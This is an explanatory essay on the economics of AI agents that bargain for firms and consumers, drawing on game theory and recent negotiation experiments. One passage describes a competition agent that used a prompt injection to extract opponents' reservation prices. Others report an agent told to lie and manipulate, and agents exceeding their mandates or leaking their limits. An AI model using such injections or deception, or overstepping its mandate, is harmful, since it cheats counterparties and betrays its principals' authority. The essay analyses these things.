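Patience is the easiest kind of toughness to quantify. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) introduced the game of alternating offers that Guha later adapted to study malice. In Rubinstein's version, the two sides can have different discount factors (δ). A side with a δ of 0.9 loses 10% of the deal's value with each round of delay, while a side with a δ of 0.98 loses 2%.

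Say the buyer proposes first. Let *x* be the share the buyer keeps when it proposes and *y* the share the seller keeps when it proposes. The seller will accept an offer now if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round and keeping *y*, which is worth δ₂*y* today. The buyer offers exactly that, and the seller would reason the same way in its own turn:

*x* = 1 − δ₂*y*

*y* = 1 − δ₁*x*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

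*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Suppose both principals have a true δ of 0.9, but either can send an agent that the other side believes has a δ of 0.98.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Buyer's share | Price of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | $78.95 |
| 0.98 | 0.9 | 84.7% | $66.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 16.9% | $93.22 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 50.5% | $79.80 |

The buyer gains by sending the patient agent whatever the seller does, and the same is true for the seller. If both send one, the price moves by less than a dollar, so neither gains much. Still, neither can safely go back to an ordinary agent, because a buyer that did so alone would pay $93.22.

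Language models respond to patience less than the formula predicts, as Liang and Xu found.

### Who pays for the waiting?

In Rubinstein's game the two sides agree in the first round, so the patient agent never has to wait and its patience doesn't hurt the principal. This depends on the seller believing that the agent is patient. A seller that still takes the buyer for an ordinary bargainer expects 47.4% of the surplus and will refuse the 15.3% that the patient agent offers.

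The agent can then hold out until the supplier changes its mind, but the manufacturer's gain still shrinks by 10% a round. If the supplier gives in after four rounds, the $33.90 gain is worth $22.24 to the manufacturer, slightly more than the $21.05 that an ordinary agent would have got at once. After five rounds it is worth $20.02, less than the ordinary agent would have got. The patient agent counts a loss of only 2% a round, so it would rather wait up to 23 rounds for its price than settle for the ordinary split immediately. By then the deal is worth about $3 to the manufacturer. The supplier loses from the delay too, so a failed attempt to look patient can leave both sides worse off.

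Fast software reduces the loss from waiting but not the gain from seeming patient, which depends on how impatient each side is compared with the other. With discount factors of 0.9998 for the buyer and 0.999 for the seller, hardly any value is lost in a round, yet the formula still gives the buyer 83%.

### When both sides do it

Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied two parties that each choose a negotiator. In the main case, each party sends someone whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both end up worse off than if they had bargained for themselves.

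If the agents bargain only over price and agree immediately, making them tougher can't leave both principals worse off, because the price only moves money between them. Both principals can lose if their tougher agents delay, fail to agree, or choose worse terms. A seller's agent that aims to maximize the seller's gain relative to the buyer's may refuse fast delivery even when it would earn both principals more.

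Relative aims also give each side a reason to keep making its agent tougher. Suppose the supplier's agent has an α of 0.5 and both sides know each other's weights. By Nash's rule, the manufacturer pays $80 if its own agent's α is 0.5, $76.67 if it is 1, and $73.33 if it is 2. Above 2 there is no deal. The manufacturer therefore does best at the limit of 2, where a slight misjudgement of the supplier's agent loses the deal. More generally, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that when each stakeholder designs its AI agent to serve itself, the choice of design becomes a game whose equilibria can harm everyone.

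Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, reached a more hopeful result. If the contracts between principals and agents are common knowledge (everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does), delegation can produce any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where neither side can gain unless the other loses. It can even make that outcome the only equilibrium free of empty threats. This is consistent with Jones, whose principals choose among negotiators, while those of Fershtman and colleagues write contracts for theirs and so have finer control. For the box, every sale between $60 and $100 is Pareto-optimal. Visible mandates can therefore secure a sale, but the price could be $61 or $99, so a principal can't tell from the theorem whether delegation will help it or its counterparty.

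The risk of losing the deal usually stops the escalation before it reaches the edge. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes a model in which both sides choose how tough to be at the same time, and more toughness always adds some risk that the talks break down. The only equilibrium is an even split, though a side that is more averse to risk gets less. A principal can use the same trade-off to decide whether to send a tougher agent. An agent that buys at $73.33 instead of $80 raises the manufacturer's gain from $20 to $26.67, so it is worth sending if it loses fewer than one in four of the deals that the ordinary agent would have made.

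Evolution can lead to a similar compromise. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, consider a population whose members meet at random to bargain, with the more successful types becoming more common. For an important class of bargaining rules, the population ends up moderately tough. As in Schelling's examples, this depends on opponents seeing the toughness and adjusting to it. If they can't see it, tough types can die out, as tough responders do in Poulsen's ultimatum game.

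### A prompt that nobody else can read

Most AI agents' mandates are private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract the other side can't observe doesn't work as a commitment if some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, the two have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows all this.

The manufacturer's choice of prompt shows why. As with a hidden α, making the prompt tougher in secret doesn't change the supplier's offers, so the manufacturer does best with an agent that accepts any final price below $100. The supplier can work this out, so it expects such an agent and asks for a high price.

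Katz thought that the conditions would typically not hold, and that commitment could therefore happen by accident. A firm may pay a salesperson a commission to make them work harder, and the commission may also change how they bargain. Because the firm has a reason to offer the commission apart from its effect on bargaining, the other side can expect it without reading the contract.

An AI agent doesn't need a commission, but training gives it bargaining habits that a prompt may not fully remove. A supplier that knows which model it faces, and how that model usually concedes, can predict some of its behaviour without seeing the prompt. In Project Swap the choice of model mattered more than the instructions, so using a model with a reputation for holding out could be a stronger commitment than any hidden instruction, provided the supplier knows that this model is doing the bargaining.

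### What happened in 180,000 negotiations

The largest experiment on tough and friendly agents is the MIT competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Its 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent met every opponent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the second, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a job contract and a lease. The contracts had several terms, so the agents could create value as well as divide it.

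Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic to the other side's needs, and dominance meant being forceful about one's own. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers separately rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings mostly matched the model's.

The regressions give the average difference in an agent's result for each extra point of warmth or dominance. The figures below are those differences multiplied by 50.

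| Result | 50 more points of warmth, all negotiations | 50 more points of warmth, completed deals | 50 more points of dominance, all negotiations | 50 more points of dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table: money gained | +$6 | −$6 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chair: money gained | +$3 | No clear difference | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract: points | +112 | −33 | No clear difference | +28 |
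| Lease: points | +226 | −90 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Warm agents often got slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but they did better overall because they reached more deals. Negotiations in this competition often ended without one. The agents agreed on 75% of the table sales, 68% of the chair sales, 69% of the job contracts and 63% of the leases.

Warm agents' higher rate of agreement also explains why they created more value. Fifty more points of warmth went with about 340 more points for the two sides together in the job negotiations, where the average was 3,267, and about 520 more in the lease negotiations, where it was 3,807. Among completed contracts, warmth made no clear difference to the total, so warm agents weren't better at finding good packages. Signing more often raised the average a lot because a failed contract negotiation gave each side only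 500 points. Dominant agents created slightly less value in the contracts they completed, but 50 more points of dominance lowered the total by less than half a percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominance raises the risk of failure, but their regressions support this only weakly. An agent's own dominance had no clear relation to its deal rate in any of the four settings, although deals were less common against more dominant opponents when the agents were negotiating over a table. Dominant agents also had longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

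Extreme toughness can backfire. One entrant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", with 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, had instructions to lie and manipulate because only winning mattered. In one negotiation it was selling the chair, which it could otherwise return to a shop for $40. The buyer could get a similar one for $120. The agent refused offers of $125 and then $120, either of which would have given it at least the whole $80 surplus, and insisted on $140 until the buyer left. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to gain much.

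"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value". It sold the same chair, with a small cushion included, for $126 to another buyer that could have paid $120 at the shop. A friendly agent can bargain very hard, so a principal that wants a tough agent doesn't need to make it rude.

### Whose gain is it?

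The supplementary regressions are more useful for deciding whom to send because they also include the opponent's traits. In the chair negotiations, an agent with 50 more points of dominance gained about $3 more, and one whose opponent had 50 more points gained about $2.50 less. If both agents are that much more dominant, the two effects nearly cancel, much as they do in Rubinstein's formula when both sides send patient agents. But 50 more points of warmth went with $3 more for the warm agent and $4.50 more for its opponent, so each principal would gain $7.50 if both agents were 50 points warmer.

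In all four settings, an agent gained more from its opponent's warmth than from its own. Each principal would therefore most like to face a warm agent but has too little reason to send one, because much of the benefit goes to the other side.

The entrants' choices fit this. On average, the 157 who submitted prompts in both rounds changed them mainly towards less warmth and more dominance after seeing their results, even though warmth, but not dominance, had been associated with higher earnings in the first round. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many had assumed a ruthless agent would do best. The change made some sense for the chair, where an extra point of dominance was worth about as much as an extra point of warmth, but warmth was clearly the better choice in the contracts.

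Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the variation in money, points and value created, so they do little to predict the outcome of any single negotiation. The researchers also didn't assign the traits at random, so a warm prompt may just have been a more careful one. The entire prompt for an agent called "Loser", which scored zero on both scales, was an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible. And GPT-4o-mini is a weak bargainer by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might ignore an insult and accept a profitable price.

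The competition also tested only hidden toughness. Agents couldn't see their opponents' prompts or names, and none had a reputation. In theory, a tough mandate is least likely to succeed under these conditions, yet more dominant agents still earned a little more when bargaining over the chair. This is probably because the theory assumes that opponents respond as well as they can, while many of these agents conceded to anyone who kept asking. Against such opponents, toughness can earn more even if it doesn't commit the agent to anything, but the advantage should shrink as opponents improve.

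### The person behind the prompt

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, found that much of the difference between agents comes from the people who instruct them, whereas the theory of delegation assumes that a principal chooses its agent's toughness on purpose. Each participant wrote one prompt for an agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. Participants could rehearse the negotiation as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won.

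Everyone had the same goal, so differences in preferences about the car shouldn't have mattered, but the results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, and a numerical representation of the prompt's text explained 63%. Switching to better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

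Project Deal found no clear effect from asking agents to be aggressive, but its agents worked from a short interview about what people wanted to trade. Participants in the Camry experiment wrote a full strategy, practised it and were paid for the result. A detailed plan for when to concede can have a large effect even if a request to be tough has little effect by itself.

A supplier would be taking a risk if it guessed a hidden mandate from what it knows about the manager who wrote it. *Agentic Interactions* reports that gender and personality helped predict how the agents did, but sometimes in the opposite direction from their effect when people bargained in person. A manager who gives way easily in person could have written a very stubborn agent.

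### What would make a mandate visible?

Showing the supplier a prompt isn't enough, because the buyer can write a second prompt that says "never pay more than $65" and show that one instead. Even if the prompt is genuine, the model may not follow it, as when an agent with a $500 budget paid $900 for a phone. A limit in the surrounding software is firmer because it blocks any acceptance above $65, whatever the model writes. The supplier also needs to know that the limit will stay in place until the negotiation ends.

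A platform that hosts both agents could provide all this by displaying each side's limit, enforcing it, and preventing either principal from changing it before a deadline, like Schelling's board that can't meet for months. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the cost of enforcing contracts and verifying identities, which would make such arrangements cheaper. The manufacturer would only have to show that its agent can't pay more than $65, without revealing that the box is worth $100 to it.

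Human oversight weakens the commitment. If an agent refers offers outside its limits to a manager, as Pactum's do, a supplier can refuse $65 and wait for the manager, who would rather pay $80 than lose the box. It is usually sensible for a principal to keep the power to rescue a failing negotiation, but doing so gives up most of the advantage of the commitment.

Reputation can make a refusal credible even without a binding commitment. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations can refuse a concession by pointing out that everyone else would ask for it too. A large buyer whose agent deals with thousands of suppliers can make this argument, but a small supplier can't. The argument works only if the other suppliers would hear about the concession, which they won't if prices are confidential.

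An agent can also reveal its limits by accident, which helps only the other side. The competition's "Inject+Voss" agent used a prompt injection, a message written so that a model treats it as an instruction. It told its opponents to list their first, second and final offers and assured them that it wouldn't see the answers. One buyer listed $100, $110 and $120 for the chair, and Inject+Voss accepted $120. Inject+Voss came second of all the agents in money gained. The injection exposes what a principal would really pay, whereas a useful commitment shows the other side a limit that is better for the principal than the true one.

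When an opponent didn't list its offers, Inject+Voss's prompt committed it to accepting an offer only after the other side had made the same one five times in a row. An opponent that knew this rule could have repeated a fair price five times and closed the deal. An opponent that didn't know it would see a seller that kept refusing, and might leave after the fourth refusal.

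## What can opposing principals do to avoid destroying value?

When a buyer and a seller keep their reservation prices secret, they will lose some worthwhile deals however well they bargain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers two sides that each know only the range in which the other's reservation price could fall. If the ranges overlap, every price within them is possible, and neither side's price gives any information about the other's, then no procedure can do all three of these things: produce a sale whenever the buyer's reservation price exceeds the seller's, leave each side expecting to do at least as well as by staying away, and run without outside money.

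The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids, mediators and anything else the two sides might try. Whatever strategies they settle on, a coordinator could ask each side for its true figure and carry out its strategy for it. The result would be the same, and neither side would gain by lying to the coordinator. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine procedures that give neither side a reason to lie, and they showed that none of these meets all three conditions.

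In the standard example, cost and value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which can stand for $0 and $100. The best possible procedure makes a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, or $25. If *d* is the difference between value and cost, the average gain per negotiation is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

Making every worthwhile sale would produce a gain of 1/6. The best procedure therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the ones that would produce the smallest gains.

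A simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. If the seller named its true cost and the buyer its true value, every worthwhile sale would happen, but a buyer that lowers its bid by $2 pays $1 less whenever the sale still goes through. When both sides shade their prices to their own best advantage, the seller asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus $8.33. The supplier with a cost of $60 asks for $65, the manufacturer that values the box at $100 bids $75, and the box sells for $70. If the box were worth only $80 to the manufacturer, it would bid $61.67, which is below the $65 ask, and the two would lose a $20 surplus.

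An outsider could pay the two sides enough to make every worthwhile sale happen. The smallest subsidy that would do this is 1/6 per negotiation, or $16.67, which equals the average gain from trade across all negotiations.

Opposing principals can lose less value by changing the conditions they bargain under. If everyone knows that the supplier's cost is below $70 and the manufacturer's value is above $90, the ranges don't overlap, and both sides always gain from trading at a fixed price of $80. Published cost data can therefore save deals without revealing either side's exact figure. Having more buyers and sellers also helps. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of studies in which the losses disappear as their numbers grow.

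Real bargaining also loses more value than the theorem makes unavoidable. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* examined about 265,000 negotiations between people over wholesale used cars. In 17–24% of them, the two sides failed to trade even though both could have gained. The best procedure the theorem allows would have completed nearly every worthwhile sale in that market, so private information explains only part of the loss. AI agents may fail for different reasons, but they can probably recover a lot of value before the theorem's limit becomes the main obstacle.

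### A mediator that sees both sides' figures

The mediator in Erdogan and colleagues' trading game came close to the maximum when it knew both sides' exact values. The researchers had supplied those values, but a mediator between two firms would have to ask for them.

Suppose the mediator promises to set the price halfway between the supplier's cost and the manufacturer's value. If the manufacturer reports a value of $85 instead of $100, it pays $72.50 instead of $80. The supplier has the same reason to exaggerate its cost. If it reports $80 and the manufacturer reports $75, there appears to be no surplus, so the mediator calls off a sale that would have created $40 of value. A better formula can reduce such losses but can't eliminate them, because the theorem applies to mediators as well.

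The mediator could inspect invoices and production records instead of relying on the firms' reports. This would make lying harder, but a supplier would still have some freedom to decide how much of its rent and salaries to count as the cost of one box. Both firms would also have to trust whoever runs the mediator with figures that the other would want to see.

The mediator could also propose terms that don't depend on what either side says. For example, it could privately ask both principals whether they would accept two-day delivery for an extra $20. Both would accept, because the faster delivery is worth $30 to the manufacturer and costs the supplier $10. Neither can improve the terms by lying, since the only alternative is no change. But if the faster delivery cost the supplier $22, the supplier would refuse, and the two would miss a joint gain of $8.

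How the mediator makes its money also matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would maximise its own profit if the two sides could trade only through it. In the standard example, it arranges a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $50, so the box with its $40 surplus stays unsold. Overall, such a broker would realise half of the possible gains and keep half of those. A platform that hosts both agents and chooses its own margin on each sale would have a similar incentive to block small deals, while one that charges a flat subscription would have less reason to do so.

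### Software that stops bad decisions

The simplest safeguard is a few lines of code that compare each price with the reservation price before the agent can accept it. This would stop the clear losses that weaker models accepted in Liang and Xu's tests, which deliberately left such checks out. The check works less well when the loss depends on something uncertain, such as how many units the buyer will resell, because the code then needs a good forecast.

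A price check also misses much of what can go wrong. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models in negotiations with a scripted counterparty over refunds, bills, deposits and private sales. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without accepting terms worse than its principal's limit, acting without a required approval or revealing a secret. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. Of all agreements reached, 48% involved at least one of these breaches.

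A price check is less able to catch an agent revealing its limit than any other breach. When Liu had a careful rule-based agent state its limit in one added sentence, its share of the available surplus fell from 70% to zero, although every deal was still within the mandate. Zero is a worst case, because Liu programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the revealed limit and then refuse to move, while today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. The models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu tried prompting and a guard written in code on one model, but neither substantially raised its success rate.

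Software could also check refusals. Before an agent walks away from a final offer, the code could compare the offer with the reservation price and alert a person if the deal would be profitable. This check would have flagged the Claude agent's refusal of 26 for an item that cost its side 22.4. It would also limit most of the damage from an unwanted relative aim. Automatically accepting every profitable final offer is riskier, because a counterparty that discovered the rule could offer the supplier $61 and wait.

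A firm also needs to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* found that identical negotiation rules produced very different behaviour in two models from the same provider and family. If a firm switched from one to the other, the messages would keep the same format, and the software connecting the agents would not flag the change in bargaining behaviour.

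### Proving what an agent will do

Suppose both firms want to be fair and adopt the same rule, that the buyer should keep at least 20% of the box's value. The supplier's agent estimates the value at $110, so it asks for $88. The manufacturer's agent estimates $100, so it will pay at most $80. The box stays unsold, even though any price between $60 and $100 would benefit both sides.

This is the central case in Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, a theoretical model of agents whose principals bind them to rules in advance. A sale requires

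(1 − η) × *m*_S ≤ (1 − σ) × *m*_B

where η is the share of the value that the seller promises to leave the buyer, σ is the share the buyer demands, and *m*_S and *m*_B are the two agents' estimates of the value. When η and σ are equal, there is a sale only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. Proof that the supplier's agent followed its rule wouldn't rescue the box, because both agents did follow their rules.

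Xie therefore distinguishes proof of the rule from proof of the information behind the price. If the supplier can prove that its data support the $110 estimate, perhaps because the parts last longer than the manufacturer assumed, the manufacturer may revise its own estimate and accept $88, which creates a sale. But a buyer that would have received an offer of $80 anyway may now pay $88 for the same box. Xie shows that a seller may therefore invest too much in proofs that help it charge more, and may also invest too little in proofs that mainly save buyers the trouble of checking.

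Proof of the rule an agent follows can make both sides less defensive. In Xie's numerical example, the seller can either let its agent charge any price or restrict it to a modest one, and the buyer can demand at least 5% or 25% of the estimated value. Without proof, the seller leaves its agent unrestricted and the buyer demands 25%. With proof, the seller restricts its agent, the buyer demands only 5%, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, before subtracting the cost of the proof. The example shows that verification can be worth its cost, but not how often it will be, because Xie chose the numbers to show that the effect is possible. Xie also assumed that an unproven promise earns the seller only a fifth of the credit that a proven one does.

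Repeated business can also restrain a seller. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester in which customers who saw a heavy discount on an item they had recently bought at a higher price ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. An agent that maximises profit on today's sale will ignore such losses unless its principal includes them in its objective. In Xie's model, a seller that values future orders holds back even without a binding rule, but stops if it can shed its reputation by taking a new identity. A software agent can do that easily unless its identity is tied to the firm's.

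Some tools for proving an agent's mandate exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, records a signed mandate separately from the payment. That record shows what the principal authorised, but it can't show what the goods were worth or whether the price was fair.

### Improving on whatever the agents would have done

The supplier and the manufacturer could avoid a costly standoff by agreeing on $80 in advance. But if each expects its own agent to win, neither will see $80 as an improvement. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken, in which two drivers each hope the other will swerve, and giving them $5 each. Which option is better depends on how they would have played.

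In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. The principals change the game their agents play so that each principal does at least as well as before, whatever the agents would have done. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld develop a version in which the new game keeps the structure of the old one but gives better results in every case.

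Suppose the two agents would normally haggle over the price of an order with slow delivery, and each can hold firm or give way. The principals then learn that two-day delivery costs the supplier $10 more and is worth $30 more to the manufacturer. They sign a contract under which the agents haggle exactly as before, but the supplier delivers in two days and charges $20 more than the price the agents reach, so each principal gains an extra $10.

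| What the agents do | Old result | Old gains (supplier, manufacturer) | New result | New gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | Slow at $80 | $20, $20 | Fast at $100 | $30, $30 |
| Only the manufacturer's agent gives way | Slow at $90 | $30, $10 | Fast at $110 | $40, $20 |
| Only the supplier's agent gives way | Slow at $70 | $10, $30 | Fast at $90 | $20, $40 |
| Neither gives way | No deal | $0, $0 | One-in-three chance of fast at $100 | $10, $10 on average |

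The lottery in the last row keeps the agents' incentives the same. If both sides got $30 whenever neither gave way, an agent facing a stubborn opponent would earn $30 by holding firm and only $20 by giving way, so it would always hold firm. With the lottery, every result is worth $10 more to each side, so no agent has a reason to change its behaviour. The principals don't have to agree on whose agent would have won.

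The argument assumes that players behave the same way in two games with the same structure, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. This is reasonable for software that only compares payoffs, but language models also react to wording and to particular numbers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* describes agents that chose an even split because it "sounds fair", and such an agent might treat $100 differently from $80. The principals could test the assumption by running copies of their agents many times in both versions of the game.

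The principals must also agree on how to divide the improvement. Any surcharge between $10 and $30 would leave both better off, so the supplier will want $29 and the manufacturer $11. Each also has a reason to misstate what speed costs it or is worth to it. If those figures are private, Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to the surcharge just as it did to the price. With this method, the principals don't have to agree on how the agents would have bargained, but they still need to know roughly what the improvement is worth.

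When price is the only open term, this kind of contract doesn't help. Every sale already uses the whole $40 surplus, so only the outcome of a failed negotiation could improve, and improving that alone would reward agents for holding firm. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a more flexible approach, in which the agents' programs "renegotiate" whenever their default behaviour would end badly for both. The principals would still have to choose a fallback that doesn't make holding firm more attractive.

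Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in a third party. For the box, the contract could require that if neither agent gives way, the sale still goes ahead but the third party gets the $40 gain. Holding firm against a stubborn opponent still earns nothing, so the agents' incentives don't change. If the third party expects this to happen in one negotiation out of ten, it would pay up to $4 in advance for the right to the gain, or $2 to each principal. It would probably offer less, because the principals know more than it does about how often their agents get stuck.

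Schemes of this kind exist for almost any game that isn't constant-sum. They can't help two principals that both have a relative weight of 1, because the game between them is constant-sum. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between the players made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games, but nobody has measured how often safe improvements are possible in commercial negotiations.

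### Rules about the other side

A developer can also limit what its model will do to a counterparty. Under Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, the model shouldn't deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. A rule like this still allows hard bargaining. The supplier's agent may ask for $95 and decline to discuss its costs, but it may not claim it would lose money at $75.

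Such a rule can save deals if counterparties trust it. A seller with a genuine outside offer of $88 may lose a sale at $92 because the buyer assumes it is bluffing. If the buyer knows that the seller's model doesn't lie, it can believe the claim. But the buyer may also conclude that an honest seller who never mentions another offer doesn't have one. And an honesty rule can't remove Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit, because the manufacturer can bid $75 without lying about what the box is worth to it.

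In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, the company wanted to learn how lawyers push for a client while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. It was also considering how often an agent should check in with its principal, and how to make it suspicious of other agents but not "paranoid". A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), mentions work on "negotiation norms" for models whose users have conflicting goals. These details come from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment, so they indicate what the company was considering but not what rules it will adopt.

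One idea was to have the principal sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which could help settle disputes about what the principal authorised. *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* describes a Project Deal participant whose agent bought a snowboard the participant already owned, and raises the question of what happens legally when an agent exceeds its mandate. If the buyer and seller were strangers, the buyer would want a refund and the seller would want to keep the money. If the seller could read the signed mandate before the sale, both could rely on it in a dispute.

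### The case for hard advocacy

When the surplus is fixed, a considerate agent doesn't create value by conceding. If the supplier's agent sells for $75 when it could have sold for $85, it has given the manufacturer $10 of the supplier's money, and the supplier may reasonably object that the agent had no right to do so.

Project Swap shows how this can happen. Anthropic told half of its agents to be ruthless and the other half to also help everyone get a book they liked. Some of the considerate agents knowingly accepted books their own person had ranked lower so that nobody would leave without one. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with the stronger Opus improved results by six times as much. People with considerate agents therefore lost little in that market. Employees swapping books may be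 happy to accept that loss, but someone who sends an agent to negotiate their salary probably wouldn't be.

Consumers may be the people who most need a firm advocate. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, notes that a car dealership can control which prices it discloses, how it communicates and what conditions it attaches to an offer. It might also limit the access that a shopper's agent has to that information. Kern's article centers on an interview with the head of CarEdge, which sells automated negotiation to car buyers and so has an interest in the argument. Still, if a developer made its consumer agents gentle while dealerships used tough ones, the main effect would be that people using the gentle agents paid more for their cars.

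Human professionals may represent one side, within limits. An American stockbroker must pass a licensing exam and seek the best available price for a client. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. An agent could meet both requirements and still bargain hard.

To bargain hard, a seller's agent also doesn't need to lie, turn down faster delivery that would profit both sides, or refuse a profitable final offer because the buyer would gain more.
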